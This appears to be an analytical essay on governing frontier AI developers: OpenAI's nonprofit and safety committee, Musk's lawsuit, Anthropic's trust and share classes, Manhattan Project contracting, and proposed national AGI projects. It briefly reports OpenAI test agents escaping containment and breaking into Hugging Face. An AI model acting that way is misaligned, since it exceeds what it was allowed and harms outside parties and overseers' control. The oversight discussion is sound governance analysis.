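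The overlap between the boards is a more immediate weakness. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", but it means that most of the Foundation's directors are supervising a board they sit on.

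The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' separate duties to each board, which the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had appointed two new directors to both boards but had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The deadline for doing so was late October. Both new directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

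### The power to halt a release

The nonprofit has its most direct power over AI models through the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, according to its tax filing for that year. The committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This lets the nonprofit intervene in a single decision without replacing directors.

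At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said the company had not pushed back. This testimony is better evidence of working control than the legal documents alone. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The delays may have been short, or the company may have been willing to wait anyway. Kolter described delays rather than refusals, so the committee's power has not been tested in a costly dispute.

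In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain attributes the pause to the company and mentions no order from the committee.

A model can also cause harm without being released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it may be able to demand changes to internal testing. A board resolution from September 2024 sets the limits of that authority, but OpenAI had not published it two years later. It is also unclear whether the committee knew about earlier failures to contain the agents.

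To intervene in time, the committee needs people who can follow what the company is doing. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive either. But the California memorandum requires the company to provide the staff, research access and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. The nonprofit's directors are therefore at least partly responsible if the committee lacks staff.

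### Musk's lawsuit

The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI, while Musk tried to enforce its original purpose in court. Musk co-founded OpenAI, donated about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that a victory for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

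A charitable trust arises when a donor gives property for a specific charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to it. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create such a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. Musk said he had given on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers said he had attached no conditions. In March 2025, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block the restructuring before trial. But she indicated she would be inclined to do so if Musk's donations had created a trust, Fortune (2025) reported.

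OpenAI also argued that a donor had no right to bring the case, but Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery, after the university failed to hire someone qualified to fill it. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue too, even though he had given through intermediaries that legally owned the money before passing it on.

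The evidence supported both sides. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote privately that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". But Altman sent Musk proposed terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not reply to either message. Those messages mattered because Musk had only three years to sue after he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged breach.

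On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had argued that OpenAI changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. His lawyers said they would appeal, and Musk said the appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026).

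The verdict did not settle whether Musk's donations created a trust or whether OpenAI broke one. The January ruling is more useful on who may enforce a charity's purpose, but it is one federal trial judge's interpretation of California law, and other courts need not follow it. It also helps only donors who can show they gave for a specific purpose, not people whose only claim is that they are part of the "humanity" OpenAI is meant to benefit.

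Even a donor with a good claim can struggle with the time limit for suing when a charity changes gradually. There may be little to prove early on, and the deadline may pass while the donor waits for clear evidence. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes more broadly that private individuals cannot reliably enforce a nonprofit's obligations.

The attorneys general are in a stronger position. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring this kind of case, and the 2025 memorandum expressly preserves the office's rights. Either attorney general would still find it awkward to challenge a restructuring that both had agreed not to oppose, unless OpenAI had withheld important information. A case about how the nonprofit has used its powers since the restructuring would be easier to justify.

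### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the nonprofit's control is mainly nominal. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, called the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's view that the control is illusory. Kolter's testimony is evidence against that view, at least for safety decisions, but Weissman's criticism is harder to answer for ordinary commercial decisions.

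Not For Private Gain also criticised the restructuring, and in September 2026 called it "a major loss for the public". But in its 2025 statement, the group said that the final version, though contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, was much better than the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no special control. The group particularly welcomed the nonprofit's authority over safety and security. It mainly regretted that the mission does not take priority in other areas, such as lobbying, and that the nonprofit lost its exclusive right to govern any AGI OpenAI builds.

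The group also worries about the Foundation's financial interests. Its warrant pays off only if OpenAI becomes far more valuable, which could bias the safety committee towards faster releases. The payoff depends on the share price after 15 years, so the Foundation also has some reason for caution, since a catastrophe before then could make the warrant worthless. But with well over $100 billion invested in OpenAI, it has a strong reason to want the company to succeed commercially.

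A less reassuring explanation for the nonprofit's power to appoint directors is that it protects OpenAI's leaders from losing control of the company. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors are mainly loyal to the company, their control of appointments will chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Class N shares can protect managers who neglect the mission as well as protecting the mission from investors.

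A stock market listing would put more pressure on this arrangement. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Under the California terms, the company generally cannot issue new shares that carry a vote for directors without the nonprofit's written consent, so buying ordinary stock would not let investors choose the board. But Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit against the mission.

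## Control by a trust and by founders: Anthropic

Anthropic has already listed its shares on the stock market, as OpenAI is preparing to do. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on November 20, 2026, with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The buyers have a claim on future profits but very little control, because a trust with no financial stake elects four of the company's seven directors, and seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on almost all other matters put to shareholders.

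### How a trust can elect directors

In an ordinary trust, trustees legally own property but must use it for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead, so there are no beneficiaries to sue. Delaware lets the document that creates such a trust name who can enforce it. Anthropic's outside lawyers explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the agreement behind the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

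The trust's only property is one share. A certificate of incorporation can separate a share's votes from its claim on profits, so Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, whose holder elects certain directors. In 2023 the Class T shares carried a very small financial claim, and by the time of the listing they carried none. The trustees therefore gain nothing through the share when Anthropic's value rises.

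The OpenAI Foundation profits when its company does, so its directors have more reasons to favour profit than Anthropic's trustees have, but two attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity. Fewer outsiders can hold Anthropic's trustees to their purpose, because Anthropic's lawyers set up the trust under Delaware's statute for non-charitable purpose trusts. An attorney general who thought the trustees were neglecting humanity's interests would therefore have a much weaker basis for intervening.

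### The 2023 design

When Anthropic published details of the trust in 2023, it explained that directors answer to shareholders and often receive stock as pay, while members of the public whom an AI system might harm have no vote in the company or contract with it. A public benefit corporation's directors may consider those people's interests, and the trust was meant to have the power to dismiss directors who did not. Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of prioritising a fast release.

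The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. From then on, the trustees were to serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments.

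The trustees were to elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They would have a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted room to correct mistakes before the stakes became too high. Investors got a board seat at the same time.

Trustees also receive advance notice of some major company actions and can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

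The most contentious part of the design was the procedure for changing it. Trustees could amend the arrangement together with shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew, but it did not publish the figures.

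### The structure at the listing

The listing left the trust's board majority in place and gave the founders a new power beside it. The founders had no extra votes before then. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which reported the plan beforehand, described it as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders. The result is five classes of stock:

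| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Ordinary |
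| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

The founders hold their Class F share through a limited liability company, Founder LLC. Any four of the seven decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If there is no majority, the LLC votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). New stock cannot dilute the 50.1%. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and the founders' extra votes then pass to ordinary shareholders.

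Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together, the seven co-founders own roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they did so now, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and would still control the general vote.

That vote fills only three board seats. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust has had the right to elect the other four since February 2026, and the right has no expiry date. But the trustees have not always kept all four seats filled. Jay Kreps, one of the directors they elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reviewed the certificate then in force. That left three directors elected by the trust and three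 elected by shareholders, and the certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trustees went about five months without the board majority they had the right to elect.

The trust was also one member short when Anthropic listed. Its four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the chair, who has served since the start; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of them has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a body may be enough for choosing directors, but it is less reassuring if the trustees must judge for themselves whether the company's safety tests are adequate.

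Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both hold board seats that the trust fills. Because the committee is part of the company's own board, it would ordinarily have only the authority the board gives it. OpenAI's equivalent committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to halt a release.

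The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating and governance committee. This gives a founder a seat on a committee that deals with the independent trust. The committee gets advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. It can also refer certain of the trust's choices to employees for a vote, which appears to be how employees can become involved.

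### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars, and its board plans to release it next month. The trustees want six more months of safety testing, but the founders and most public investors want to release it as planned.

The trustees first have to find out about the problem. They can ask the company for test results, but an ordinary release probably does not require advance notice. The examples loops gives of events that do, taken from the October certificate, are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of a majority of the shares. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The 2023 descriptions and the October certificate support a weaker reading, in which trustees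 learn of certain actions early and then have to act through the directors they elect.

The trustees cannot order a delay, but they can tell their four directors that they want one and replace any who refuse. Anthropic's registration statement gives the trust the authority to remove these directors as well as elect them, though it qualifies this with the word "generally".

Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could appoint only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority, so the fourth seat could decide the outcome. If the founders, or directors friendly to them, control the approval, they could refuse every candidate who favours delay. The trustees would then have to persuade whoever already holds the seat. If the seat is empty and the tie-break in the October certificate still applies, a 3–3 vote would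 leave the decision to Dario Amodei.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the referral to employees covers the choice of directors, the founders could ask them to reject the trustees' candidates before the release date. If it covers only the choice of new trustees, it would not help the founders in this dispute, but it could affect who sits on the trust in the next one.

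It is hard to predict how employees would decide. Many own Anthropic stock and would lose money from a long delay, but many also know the model well, and some joined the company because of its concern with safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's structure gives employees a formal role in such a dispute, which is probably better than leaving them only the threat of a walkout. But it also makes the trust's independence depend partly on people who work for the founders.

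The founders can use their Class F share to fill the other three board seats and to pass or defeat ordinary shareholder proposals. They cannot use it to vote out the trust's directors, and they could not easily amend the certificate to remove the trust's seats. In Delaware, the board must first propose an amendment, and the holders of a class of stock normally get a separate vote on a change that harms that class's rights. Because the trust is the only holder of Class T, it could normally block such a change.

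The existing directors could also go to court, because they act for the company until the trustees replace them, and the company is one of the parties that can enforce the trust. They could claim that the trustees were abusing their position and ask a judge to block the changes. They could point to the trust's purpose, which requires the trustees to see that Anthropic balances shareholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of those it affects. The trustees could answer that avoiding a disaster justifies losing six months of revenue. A judge would probably be reluctant to settle a disagreement about AI testing, but even a short court order might last until the release.

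Public investors have the fewest options. They can sell their shares, and those who own enough stock can sue the new directors over the balancing duty, though they would probably lose. Large, long-standing shareholders may be able to sue the trustees too. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, but their shares carry no general vote. They have more leverage as suppliers than as shareholders. Google, for example, has agreed to provide up to $10 billion in further financing, subject to conditions. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

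If the trustees get their majority, the new board can order the delay and dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. The founders could still elect Dario Amodei to one of their three seats, so he might be dismissed as chief executive but remain a director. On paper, the trustees have a good chance of winning if they can fill the fourth seat and the employees cannot or do not overrule them. However, they would have to act within a month, with one trustee missing and the founders opposing them.

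### Whether shareholders can override the trust

Critics have long suspected that the 2023 failsafe made the trust much weaker than it looked. If a few large investors could form the required supermajority, the trustees might avoid doing anything those investors disliked. Outsiders could not judge this risk because Anthropic published neither the thresholds nor the trust agreement.

The company's certificate of incorporation offered some reassurance. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an online analysis of an earlier version, found that changing the trust's rights under it required both a set level of shareholder support and the consent of at least 75% of the board. Once the trust elected three of five directors, those directors could block such a change. In the October 2026 certificate, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into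 ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes.

But this only protects the trust from changes to the certificate. loops infers that the failsafe is in the trust agreement. The certificate also refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which could require the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. Four days before Anthropic filed for its listing, Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

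The listing documents also confirmed how many directors the trust elects, that it can remove them, how it appoints trustees, and what ends the founders' extra votes. They provide a safeguard, though a much weaker one than the trust, in case the Class T share disappears or passes to someone not bound by the mission. KSL reports that directors would then still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

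The new share classes also change who could use the failsafe, even if its wording has stayed the same. If it requires 75% of the general vote, the founders, who have 50.1%, would need the support of about half the Class A votes. If it requires 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. In both cases, investors could not use it without the founders. If the failsafe instead counts all stock by ownership, including Class N, the founders' tenth would matter much less. Amazon and Google could together block a 75% majority, but would need many other shareholders to reach one.

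The original worry was that investors would discipline the trustees. That now looks less likely if the failsafe counts votes, because Amazon and Google have no votes and public shareholders have only a minority. The founders are now the more plausible threat, since in a dispute like the one above they might persuade enough public shareholders to help them change the trust. Publishing the agreement and the thresholds would settle these questions, and it is hard to see what legitimate secret that would reveal.

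### Insulation from investors and concentration of power

The argument for insulating Anthropic from investors is that public shareholders will see results every quarter and may react badly to a delay. In a letter accompanying the prospectus, the founders keep the option of moving more slowly for the sake of safety, even if Anthropic would lose ground to competitors. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that their example is a model they first held back from wide release because of its hacking ability. That decision is evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show that the founders needed extra votes, because they made it before they had any and while Anthropic was still private.

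Mowshowitz expects less restraint. He thinks the filing downplays both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company will not slow frontier model development unless the whole industry does. If he is right, the structure protects the founders' freedom to compete as much as to stop.

Shareholders are also a check on bad management, one that Anthropic has mostly removed. Vonk observes that governments are the main remaining source of oversight. Founder control has not generally been bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising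 companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, which may explain some of the gap. Share returns also don't measure harm to the public, which Anthropic gives as the reason for its structure.

Control of Anthropic is less concentrated than control of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the whole board. Anthropic's founders cannot choose a majority of its board, and no single founder controls the Class F share. This is a meaningful check as long as the trustees are willing to oppose the founders. Having no financial stake makes that easier for them, but their closeness to the company makes it harder. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, but a trustee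 who might later want an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. Requiring trustees to wait several years before working for the company would remove much of that problem.

The trust's share of control will grow as the founders leave. Once their Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Staggered terms are an old defence against takeovers, but they add little while the trust still fills four seats, because someone who bought every Class A share could choose only three directors. They would matter much more if the Class T share had gone too, since a buyer would then need two annual elections to win a majority. Staggered terms could also make it harder for the trustees to replace directors. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors with staggered terms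 only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Trustees who merely disagreed with their directors about a release might then have to wait up to three years to replace them.

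## Government ownership with private contractors

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a charity, a trust and a few founders choose who runs the company. To build the atomic bomb, the United States government instead owned the factories, the nuclear material and the inventions, and paid companies and universities to do the work. This model later became known as government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). People who want a "Manhattan Project" for AGI are invoking it, although some of their plans involve no government ownership.

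### The wartime contracts

General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He asked the chemical company DuPont to build a plutonium industry from nothing. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history, the company's engineers reviewed the research for a week and concluded that regular production might be possible in 1945, but that the odds were poor even on favourable assumptions.

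DuPont accepted anyway. The government covered its costs and paid a fee of one dollar, because DuPont wanted no profit after critics had called it a war profiteer following the First World War. The government took all patent rights arising from the work and indemnified DuPont against losses and liabilities. DuPont insisted on complete control. It designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and the Chicago physicists who had developed the process took a subordinate role.

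Radiation injuries can appear years after exposure, so the indemnity mattered a great deal to DuPont. In a passage from his memoir, reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, Groves recalls that DuPont also wanted the president's approval. Roosevelt initialled a letter explaining that the government was taking responsibility for the unusual hazards, and DuPont kept a copy. Liability therefore gave DuPont no reason to be careful, though the company also had no profit to gain by cutting corners. Safety depended on DuPont's own engineering habits and on the Army, which was in a hurry.

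The government treated patents as a means of control. The project's official history, *MDH B1V13 General Patents*, records that a presidential directive led to all later contracts including a clause that assigned inventions to the government. Officials renegotiated older contracts to match. Inventions that predated the project were harder to deal with. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had patented a way of slowing neutrons that most military and industrial uses of atomic energy relied on. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes the resulting dispute over royalties, which outlasted the war.

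The University of California had much less control over Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, than DuPont had over Hanford. Under a 1943 contract, the university employed the scientists and bought their equipment, but most of its regents did not know what the laboratory was for. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, answered to Groves. The Army had planned to make the scientists officers but dropped the idea after several objected that military rank would hinder research.

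DuPont could also leave. It asked to be replaced at Hanford in September 1945 and withdrew the following year, despite a plea from the secretary of war. General Electric took over. When the government wanted new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, in 1950, DuPont demanded full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming their importance. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was again one dollar. DuPont stayed at Savannah River until 1989.

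### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the national laboratories

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a commission of five civilians appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The War Department had backed a different bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission. The Atomic Energy Commission became the sole owner of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. No company could own a power reactor. Also in 1946, the United States proposed international ownership through the Baruch Plan, but the proposal failed.

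The Act also made secrecy the default. Information about the design of weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power was "restricted data". It was secret from the moment it was conceived until the commission released it, a rule lawyers call "born secret". A joint committee of 18 members of Congress oversaw the commission and had a right to full and current information, but most other legislators saw little.

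The Atomic Energy Commission kept the wartime contractors and turned their sites into national laboratories. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and materials and sets the programme and budget. The contractor earns a fee and employs the staff, so civil service pay scales do not apply. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories today.

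The government can replace a contractor without closing the laboratory. After a series of security and management failures, it put the Los Alamos contract out to competition, and in 2006 the University of California went from sole operator to member of a consortium. Most of the staff stayed at the laboratory under the new employer. OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft in 2023, but a weapons designer who quits Los Alamos has no rival American company to join and must leave classified information behind.

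### Private reactors and the end of the commission

By 1954 the state monopoly had become an obstacle to nuclear power. Britain was building a large power station, and the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid that June. President Eisenhower wanted American companies to invest, but the law barred them from owning reactors and seeing most of the relevant science. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence from the commission, gave them access to restricted data if their staff had clearance, and allowed patents on civilian uses. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Companies also wanted protection from accident claims, which Congress provided in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

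The commission now had to both promote an industry and judge whether its products were safe. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's environmental rules made "a mockery" of the law. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that its safety criteria for emergency cooling systems were adequate. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

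The 1974 reform, usually cited to show that a promoter should not regulate, mostly covered private reactors. The agency that owned the government's weapons plants also oversaw their safety, and its successor, the Energy Department, still largely does. In 1988 Congress added an outside safety board, which can make recommendations but cannot order a plant to close. A state AGI project would resemble those plants more than a private power station, so it would have the same conflict of interest unless Congress extended the separation of promotion and regulation to cover it.

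### Proposals for a national AGI project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It called for multi-year federal contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their orders under defence procurement rules. This is a subsidy and purchasing programme, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The companies would keep their laboratories, and the recommendation would not let the government halt a training run.

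Partial nationalisation would go further. The US government might buy a stake in a developer, or take a "golden share", which carries vetoes over particular decisions but little or no claim on profits. In 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and a golden share in US Steel that lets the president block plant closures. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of a model or the sale of its trained parameters.

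The government might also control a developer without owning any of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government claimed enough of the available computing power, it could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act allows this, but notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

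The third option is a single government project that replaces private AGI development. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this is a good idea and asks how to make it less dangerous. Her central proposal is for Congress to give a board of technical experts binding authority over major decisions, such as training a new model or expanding what an existing one is allowed to do. Before each stage, the project would have to make a positive case that proceeding is safe. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

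The board would depend on what the staff told it. Teams would report every quarter, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous capabilities. The reporting thresholds would be well below the thresholds for stopping, to leave time to act. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the process would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it.

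| | The commission's 2024 recommendation | Partial nationalisation | A centralised project as Hastings-Woodhouse designs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Private capital plus federal contracts | Private capital plus a federal stake or compulsory orders | Federal |
| Staff | Company employees | Company employees | Project teams, with a separate team for each line of safety research |
| Security | Left open | Whatever the contract or share terms require | State protection of models, with plans for theft and sabotage |
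| Command | Company executives | Company executives, subject to government vetoes | The executive branch, with board approval for key steps |
| Oversight | Ordinary scrutiny of federal spending | Company boards, courts and the officials who hold the veto | The board, internal auditors, a separate risk team and protected dissent |

### What has changed since 1942

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money, while Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 sold about $94 billion of stock. The government's money gave it control in 1942 because no private investor would have funded a plutonium plant and no private customer could have bought the product. AI companies have investors and earn revenue from businesses and the public. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, which a company of Anthropic's size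 can afford to lose.

A GOCO contract also depends on the state supplying the facilities and the contractor supplying the expertise, but AI companies already have both. The government would have to buy or seize their data centres, or build its own and compete for chips. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which for Anthropic alone could exceed a trillion dollars. Seizing property before settling whether the law allows it would be risky. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills without authority from Congress.

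Staffing the project would also be difficult, because many AI researchers are foreign citizens and the leading ones are rich enough not to need a job. The Manhattan Project also depended on émigrés, but they had joined a war against the country many of them had fled. Researchers might be similarly motivated if a project began after a disaster, but probably not if it began with a compulsory order to an unwilling company.

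The Hanford analogy works much better for a narrower project than for nationalising a whole company. The government could build one secure data centre, hire a developer to operate it, and require the most hazardous work to take place there. It could then control the next dangerous training run without owning a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

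The US government has already tried to control an AI developer without owning it. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were purely contractual. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department was using the model.

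On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

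Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly every claim. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read this to mean covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. She found that the department had not properly considered milder measures, that the wrong under secretary had prepared the risk assessment, and that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. She also observed that the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

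The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law that covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority did not think manipulation required bad motives. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. Judge Karen Henderson replied in dissent that Congress had been thinking of deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes a supply-chain risk of any contractor able and willing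 to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable.

The different wording of the two statutes partly explains the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about how far to trust the government's account of its motives. On retaliation, Lin's reading of the facts is more persuasive, given how quickly the paperwork followed the public announcement. The Pentagon's argument is stronger on its choice of supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Lin agreed that the department could choose another vendor, but rejected the much broader punishment.

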